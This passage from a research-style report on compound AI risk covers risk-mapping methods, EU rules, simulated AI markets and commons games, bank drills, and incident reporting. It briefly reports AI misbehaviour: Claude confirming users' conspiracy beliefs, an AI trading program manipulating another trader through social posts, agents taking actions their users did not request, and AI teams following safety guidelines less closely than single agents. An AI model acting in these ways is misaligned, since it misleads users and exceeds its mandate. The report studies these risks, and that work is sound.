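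STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether the double promise matters more than the absent manager. It also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram, and an analyst could easily leave out the developer of the base model, which gives no orders to anybody on the grid. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and more. But Leveson devised the method, and the number of scenarios found doesn't show whether they include the important ones.

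### Maps of catastrophic AI risk

Chin has drawn simpler maps for six catastrophic risks and classified each along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from the AI's competence or its failures, whether humans or AI cause it, whether one agent or many take part, whether the path is linear, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether it is a direct or second-order effect.

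The three risks that companies usually test for, weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control, are all classified as linear risks with a single agent. A blackout caused by four operators' forecasts would be unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, and most of its victims would be outsiders. The classification therefore helps explain why the usual tests would miss it.

Of the six risks Chin maps, gradual loss of control is the closest to the indirect causal chains in this report, since it is also unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. The map follows the economic route to gradual disempowerment, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to lost autonomy. Chin thinks little can be done at the start of this path because people want capable AI. Most remedies have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

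This outline is reasonable, but it gives one route and no probabilities, as Chin acknowledges. Chin also recommends STPA for non-linear risks but maps this risk as a flowchart. Chin uses the 2010 flash crash as the historical precedent because traders adopted their programs over years and the crash then took minutes. The crash supports the idea that slow adoption can end in a sudden event, but it is poor evidence for a lasting loss of control, since prices recovered most of their losses almost at once.

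Wisakanto and colleagues go further and adapt the nuclear industry's whole approach, *probabilistic risk assessment*, to AI. Using their workbook, an assessor goes through an AI system's abilities, knowledge, connections and areas of impact. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor then traces paths forward from the system and backward from the harm, and rates likelihood and severity in broad bands rather than exact figures.

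Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Breadth suits compound pathways, and an assessor who worked backward from the electricity supply might well find the blackout. But the workbook covers one AI system at a time, so the assessor would still have to find out what the other three operators use.

Researchers have produced numerical risk estimates mainly for misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into how often attempts occur, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. It takes a baseline from historical data, and experts estimate how much a model with given test scores would change each number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. The method could in principle cover the four operators,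 but someone would first have to link a test score to the chance of a shared error.

Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Checking this assumption takes much more work as inputs are added, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related and one with ten has 45. In the electricity example, assuming independence left out two thirds of the risk.

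### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risk. It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through companies that build on the model.

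The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply. It is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
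- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure. Possible sources of risk include the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. For each risk they identify, developers write scenarios, test the model, map how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. A conscientious developer could draw the map of the four operators under these rules.

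The definition of systemic risk gives developers good reason not to map these pathways. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with regret, that a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If an older model would have made the same mistake about electric heating, the blackout falls outside the definition, however many people it affects. A model can also lose its classification as one of the most advanced when newer ones overtake it, even though the operators still use it and the danger hasn't changed.

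The gap is widest for risks that arise between firms. Suppose the four forecasts relied on four developers' models, which shared a weakness because they were trained on data from the same winters. Each developer has to assess the risks that stem from its own model, and could truthfully report that an error in that model would cause no blackout because the other operators would cover the shortage. Hacker and colleagues object that finance research has for decades located systemic risk in such interactions rather than in the individual parts.

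The Code's tests for acceptable risk have a similar bias. For the four listed risks, developers must define risk levels by a model's abilities, though they may add other measures. A model with a thousand customers could then be at the same level as a model with one. For other risks, developers may choose different criteria, such as a limit on how many operators in one region rely on the model.

Developers can't assess what they have no way of knowing. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may confine these duties to certain large models for practical reasons, and ask only that they not limit the definition of systemic risk to those models. An electricity regulator is better placed than developers to map this pathway. It could require operators to disclose which base model their forecasts use, much as European financial regulators collect registers of banks' technology contracts.

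Incident reports would come too late to prevent the first blackout, and they might be slow to follow it. A developer has two days to report that its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But a blackout that engineers fix in a day may not count as irreversible, and the developer might not know that its model contributed.

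### What nobody thought to draw

The main objection to all these methods is that a map contains only what its makers imagined. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft's system for clearing smoke also failed, because the malfunction cut power to it.

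Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. This applies more to the list of pathways than to the risk estimates, because an analyst can also overestimate the probability of a listed pathway.

A more systematic search helps, for example one that traces paths in both directions. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Differences in the results show which assumptions matter. Two teams might disagree tenfold about the total risk but still agree that an alarm is better than a larger reserve, which may be all the operators need to know.

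But teams that have read the same accident reports may all overlook the same pathway. Some researchers now use language models as simulated experts, which is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to help estimate the risks of AI can be circular. If the simulated experts ran on the same base model as the forecasts, they might omit electric heating too.

A better reply is to choose barriers that work against causes nobody has mapped. Suppose the operators have overlooked frozen gas pipelines, which have a 4 percent chance each winter of shutting down power stations and causing a regional shortage. The real risk of a blackout is then about 1.2 percent instead of 0.6 percent. The alarm reduces this only to about 0.72 percent, because it compares demand with the forecast and would not detect a loss of supply. The larger reserve covers a shortage from any cause, so it reduces the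 risk to about 0.4 percent.

The alarm is better than the reserve if the map is complete, but not if the map leaves out half the danger. With these numbers, the reserve is better once unmapped causes have more than a 0.8 percent chance of producing a shortage each winter, and few people who have worked with power grids would put the chance lower than that.

An incomplete map is also more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is acceptable. If a regulator will tolerate a 0.1 percent chance of a blackout each winter and a well-supported map shows 0.6 percent, the operators have to act, whatever else the map has missed. If it shows 0.05 percent, the regulator still doesn't know whether the region is safe, because the missing pathways could bring the total above 0.1 percent.

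## Measuring compound risk through simulations, drills and monitoring

The four electricity operators could draw their map in a week, but they would then need real probabilities for it. Those could come from simulations of many AI agents, drills, records of how people use AI, and reports of past incidents. Different organisations hold each kind of evidence, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

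### Markets full of AI traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market for a single asset whose true value the researchers controlled. That value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Language models traded alongside *noise traders*, simple programs that buy and sell at random. The models saw the price, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the true value.

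The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more noise traders with language models. Then they gave every trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the pricing error grew as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. When the comments were neutral, every order the models placed pushed the price towards the true value. When the comments were misleading, 68 percent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, compared with 54 percent from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

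The warning sign here is a pricing error that grows with AI's share of trading. But the comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. A real firm would probably tell its model to distrust such comments. The experiment also had only three runs of each condition, and all the language models in a given market were copies of one model.

In a separate test, seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. Ross and colleagues compared the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value could not explain. This unexplained trading was more similar in pairs of more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging even a very large number of these models would remove only about half the variance in their unexplained trading, as much as averaging two independent traders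 would. The pairwise results are less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how to take this further by feeding language models' measured decisions into a market model to find how many agents it takes to cause a crash. The misleading comments could also come from an AI. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a trading program that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed the public mood, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

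### Shared resources and AI teams

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for games in which acting selfishly benefits each player but hurts the group. In one game, players can pay into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally among everyone. In another, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

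The models wrote 9,216 strategies as short programs, half for users who wanted to help the group and half for selfish ones. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choice of model and attitude that earned other users more. These were the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible total for the group and 100 is the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
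|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Shared harvest | 91 | 15 |

In the larger groups, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up selfish.

Some of this comes from the games rather than the AI. A player who pays 1 into the common fund gets back 2 divided by the number of players, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each player therefore loses more by cooperating in a large group, and people who copied one another in the same way might do just as badly. The players also couldn't talk to one another or make rules.

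Letting agents talk doesn't always help them preserve a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to do so in GovSim, an earlier simulation in which language models discuss how to share a resource such as a fishery. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which five agents could also propose rules and vote on them. When the fishery couldn't support all five, the agents readily proposed rules that would have saved the group by removing a member, but they almost never passed them. Their reluctance wasn't clearly a fault, since many people would hesitate too, but anyone who looked only at the proposals would have expected the group to survive.

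AI agents working as a team can also behave worse than a single agent. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports on tests of five models and 90 team configurations across 12 tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines. The teams got better business results than single agents but followed the guidelines less closely.

### Do simulated results carry over?

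Researchers hold most of this data themselves and can rerun a simulation as often as they like. But real institutions have lawyers, regulators and slow committees, and real traders can stop trading when prices look wrong. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such features could make the effects they found larger or smaller.

Simulations are weakest where a language model plays a human. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a benchmark of twenty behavioural datasets on which even the best models matched people only modestly. A simulated bank run with AI "customers" is therefore poor evidence of what real customers would do. The problem is smaller when the models play AI agents, though a company's real agents would have different instructions and run on newer models.

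*Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends using market simulations to generate hypotheses rather than predictions, which seems right. For example, the experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that false news should distort prices more in shares where AI does more of the trading. To check this, a regulator would need to know which orders came from AI and which models placed them. But none of the studies that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviewed recorded coordination between different firms' AI agents in a live market.

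### Stress tests and planned outages

Drills avoid some of these problems because they involve the real organisation. The best-known kind is the bank stress test. A regulator describes an imaginary recession, perhaps one where unemployment doubles and house prices fall by 30 percent, and each bank works out how much it would lose. If a bank has capital worth 14 percent of its risk-weighted assets and would lose 5 percentage points, it ends with 9 percent, which the regulator compares with a minimum. A bank that falls below the minimum may have to raise money or cut its dividends.

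Testing banks one at a time can miss what happens when they all sell the same assets. The Bank of England also runs system-wide exploratory scenarios, in which banks, insurers and funds say how they would respond to the same shock. The Bank then works out the combined effect. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) includes such a scenario on private markets.

These tests take place on paper, but in a planned outage engineers switch off a real system. Netflix has done this for over a decade with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to fix whatever breaks. Paper exercises show what people think they would do, so they can miss problems that an outage may expose, such as an emergency phone list stored on the server that was shut down.

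Financial authorities planned or held several AI-related exercises in 2026. In January, a committee of British MPs called for stress tests of AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank would war-game such a shock and might add a resulting wave of loan defaults to its bank stress tests. In April, the Bank told the MPs that it was already running scenarios and simulations, and that its testing would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026).

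Cyber experts from the G7 countries finished a cross-border coordination exercise on May 18, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). In October, Japan's finance minister said the G7 would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, as Colliander (2026) reports in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*. The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentioned only discussions of AI's effect on cyber risk and of how to strengthen "collective preparedness".

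*Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the largest American banks have worked out how they would protect accounts and keep operating after a large-scale attack. European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wants firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

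Bailey's scenario is the closest to a compound pathway. Most of the other plans concern cyberattacks or economic shocks, but a company can lose a supplier without either, as Anthropic's customers found in June. It can rehearse that loss without waiting for a regulator.

### A week without the AI supplier

Suppose a bank uses AI for customer service, fraud checks and programming, and that all of these products rely on one developer's model. It could run the following test:

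1. During the month before, list 60 tasks that involve AI, and record how long each takes and how often it goes wrong.
2. Agree when to stop. The bank might end the test if extra fraud losses reach £100,000 or urgent callers wait more than two hours.
3. Tell staff that a test will happen some time in the next three months, but not when.
4. One Monday at nine, block the developer's model everywhere, including inside products from other companies.
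5. Mix past cases with known answers into the week's real work.
6. Reconnect the model a week later, and time how long it takes to clear the backlog.

The test has to last a week because people can cover for almost anything for a day. By Thursday they are tired of working late, and the jobs they put off on Monday have become urgent.

| Measure | How the bank gets it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
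| Time to restore service | Hours until a service handles 90 percent of its usual volume | Customer service 5 hours, fraud checks 31 hours |
| Error rate | Share of the planted cases that staff get wrong | 2% with AI, 5% without |
| Tasks no one can still do | Listed tasks that nobody completes correctly all week | 4 of 60 |

The four lost tasks are the most worrying result. More staff or overtime could speed up the fraud checks, but they wouldn't help with a task that nobody at the bank understands. If one of the four is repairing an old payments program, the bank needs to train somebody to do it before it actually loses the AI.

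The bank needs many planted cases to measure the error rate. With 100 cases in each condition, the hypothetical result would be two errors against five, which could easily be random variation. The bank would need about 600 cases in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

A hospital couldn't safely switch off its dose checks like this, but it could hide the software's warnings from everyone except a safety officer, who would step in whenever a patient was in danger. The hospital would then learn which errors its staff catch unaided, without letting the errors they miss reach patients.

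A drill can make an organisation look better prepared than it is, because staff who know it will end in a week can put off difficult work. A drill at one bank also can't show whether the backup supplier could cope if all its customers needed it at once. Several banks could hold their drills together, but it would be cheaper for a regulator to ask each backup supplier how much capacity it has promised in total and compare that with how much it has. The regulator would also have to ask for the drill results, since a bank that did badly has little reason to publish them.

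### Signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million chats

People can lose influence to AI even when it never fails. Drills don't test for that, but records of ordinary use might reveal it. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to reflect their values. In one severe pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In another, users asked Claude to write messages to a partner and sent them unchanged.

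The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The filter kept almost 90 percent of the relevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each danger as absent, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels this is a loose standard, since a moderate case rated as severe counts as a match.

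Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two each appeared in more than 0.01 percent. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent, for example by sending a message they later regretted. These last two figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret something.

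At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. But rates this low are very sensitive to rating errors. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000.

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe danger rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models probably don't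 fully explain it either.

The trend may not hold for all conversations, because people choose which ones to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 20 dangerous ones and 500 complaints about faulty code or wrong answers. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, the dangerous share of rated conversations rises from 2 to 3.3 percent, even though the 20 dangerous conversations are unchanged. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. A developer could avoid the bias from voluntary ratings by classifying a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping only the totals, which would also protect privacy.

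User satisfaction is a poor warning sign. Approval was higher than average for conversations that posed a moderate or severe danger, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was lower than average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgement.

Only Anthropic can examine these conversations, but the researchers published their rating instructions, so other developers could apply them to their own users' conversations. The method would still miss much of what matters for gradual disempowerment. For example, if the officials in a ministry approved everything an AI recommended, their conversations with it would be calm and technical, and the filter might discard them.

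### Delegation and lost power

Data on how much work people hand over to AI are patchy. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that users delegated a complete task in 39 percent of conversations, up from 27 percent around the start of that year. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, about 77 percent of use followed an automation pattern. These figures are more than a year old and cover only one developer.

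Banks have some newer evidence, though no published totals. Mills reports that customers have been giving AI agents their passwords, and that some agents seem to have taken actions their users hadn't asked for. One economist has suggested that even if each agent did its job, agents could cause a bank run by moving their users' savings to accounts that pay more interest. A bank with £50 billion in deposits and £8 billion in ready cash could run out of cash once agents control 20 percent of the deposits, because they could withdraw £10 billion in an afternoon. The bank is in the best position to track that percentage, if it can tell agents from people.

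However, the amount people delegate doesn't show how much power they have lost, since they may be able to take the work back. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a paper from August, sets four conditions for a measure of power when an AI only gives advice:

- It doesn't rely on assumptions about which goals are likely, because the person already has particular goals.
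- It reflects the ability to change outcomes and not the luck of being in a good position.
- It gives the AI no power if the advice has no effect, and as much power as an AI acting directly if the person always obeys.
- It allows a subtraction that gives one number for what the person has lost.

In Oberman's model, a person follows the AI's advice a fraction e of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes with each round of advice:

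e next = (1 − d) × e + g × (1 − e)

where g is how strongly the advice builds reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. If g is 0.1 and d is 0.05, reliance starting from zero levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or about two thirds.

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever advice the AI gives. Suppose a driver can always find the right road unaided and scores 1 point for each correct turn. If the driver comes to rely on the AI for two thirds of the turns, bad advice could ruin all of those, so the driver can guarantee an average of only a third of a point per turn. Oberman's index of loss subtracts the value of what actually happens from what the person could have achieved alone. If the AI's directions are perfect, the driver still scores 1 point per turn and the index is zero. Anyone using the index to look for gradual disempowerment would therefore also have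 to track what the person can guarantee.

Short tests can also miss the problem. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI that maximizes approval has no reason to build reliance in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round session.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and its baseline is always the skills people started with. But an organisation could measure e. Suppose loan officers working without AI approve 10 percent of a set of unsound applications, and approve 55 percent when a planted recommendation wrongly tells them to approve. In Oberman's model, the second figure is 0.10 × (1 − e) + e, so e is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.5. A bank that repeated this test every year could tell whether its officers were checking less, which a count of overruled recommendations can't show.

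### Incident reports that cross company lines

Incident databases are meant to show what has already gone wrong, but many rely on news coverage, which favours dramatic events. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, has an entry about a central bank preparing for something that hasn't happened, *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026). The entry makes clear that there was no harm, but a count of entries is partly a count of newspaper articles. If four electricity forecasts were each too low on the same mild evening, this would not make the news, although it would be much better evidence of a compound pathway.

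Reporting laws have a different gap, because they usually focus on one developer and one event. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The invented blackout killed thousands of people, but no model in it did any of those things, so neither SB 53's definition nor the EU's rule on high-risk systems would cover it.

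Stricter duties on developers would not be enough to close this gap. Reed and colleagues observe that nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. The companies that use AI may not be ready to report on it either. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 72 percent of banks lacked ways to shut down a faulty AI model and report its failure (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, so it benefits from such findings, but even half that figure would be worrying.

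A report that could reveal a chain across several firms would need at least these fields:

- the base model and version behind each AI product, and the cloud it ran on
- what the AI produced, who acted on it, and at what exact time
- which barriers worked, which failed, and which nobody tried
- any reserve, check or job that the organisation had cut in the past few years because the AI worked well
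- the fallback, and how long it took to start
- other organisations affected, with a shared reference number that links their reports
- whether the event caused harm or was a near miss.

In the invented region, the cuts were the reason most of the patients died. Most incident forms would leave out the cuts, because people don't think of a diesel order from two years ago as part of an incident.

Suppose the four operators each report a forecast that was far too low. If each forecast has a 5 percent chance of such an error and the errors are independent, the chance of all four on the same evening is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. A regulator who saw the reports together would therefore suspect a shared cause. The base model listed in the reports would suggest one possibility, but freak weather might have caused the same error with any model, so the regulator should also check how accurate the forecasts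 from operators with other models were that evening.

Companies will leave embarrassing details out of incident reports if they expect punishment. To avoid this problem in American aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976. A similar body for AI would get more honest reports, but a rise in their number might mean either that AI had become more dangerous or that people had become more willing to report.

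### Scoring predictions about disasters that haven't happened

None of this evidence can directly confirm an estimate of catastrophic risk. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe is no higher than 0.1 percent a year, we would need about 3,000 years without one. AI systems change completely within a few years, so nobody can collect such a record.

Forecasters can predict the earlier steps of a pathway and see whether they are right. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one forecaster says there is an 80 percent chance that a bank will restore its fraud checks within 24 hours, and another says 40 percent. The bank takes 31 hours, so they score 0.64 and 0.16. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A single score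 means little, but after 50 drills it would be fairly clear whose predictions to trust.

Drills are especially useful for scoring predictions because many predictions are conditional. A forecast of what will happen if a supplier fails can't be scored until one does, and a drill causes that failure on purpose.

The electricity operators could test their own map in this way. In the map, staff have a 50 percent chance of overriding a bad forecast too late. Suppose the operators feed a false forecast to 20 control-room teams in a training simulator, and 17 react too late. If the 50 percent figure were right, the chance of at least 17 late reactions would be only about 1 in 800. Replacing it with the 85 percent seen in the simulator raises the estimated risk of a blackout from 0.6 to about 1 percent each winter. The map also includes a 4 percent chance each winter that a shared error makes all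 four forecasts too low. If 25 similar regions went four winters without such an error, the 4 percent figure would probably be too high, since the chance of such a run would be under 2 percent if it were right.

Forecasters should publish all their predictions before the event, including the dull ones, or they will remember only their successes. Their predictions should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year. Someone who predicts that most outages will end within a day will usually be right without learning anything about the outages that last longer.

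The last steps of a pathway remain the hardest to check. A team that predicts one-day outages very well may be badly wrong about a month-long one, when fuel runs out and staff stop coming to work. Its record on short outages supports its estimates of how a disaster would begin, but is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop the disaster from becoming a catastrophe.
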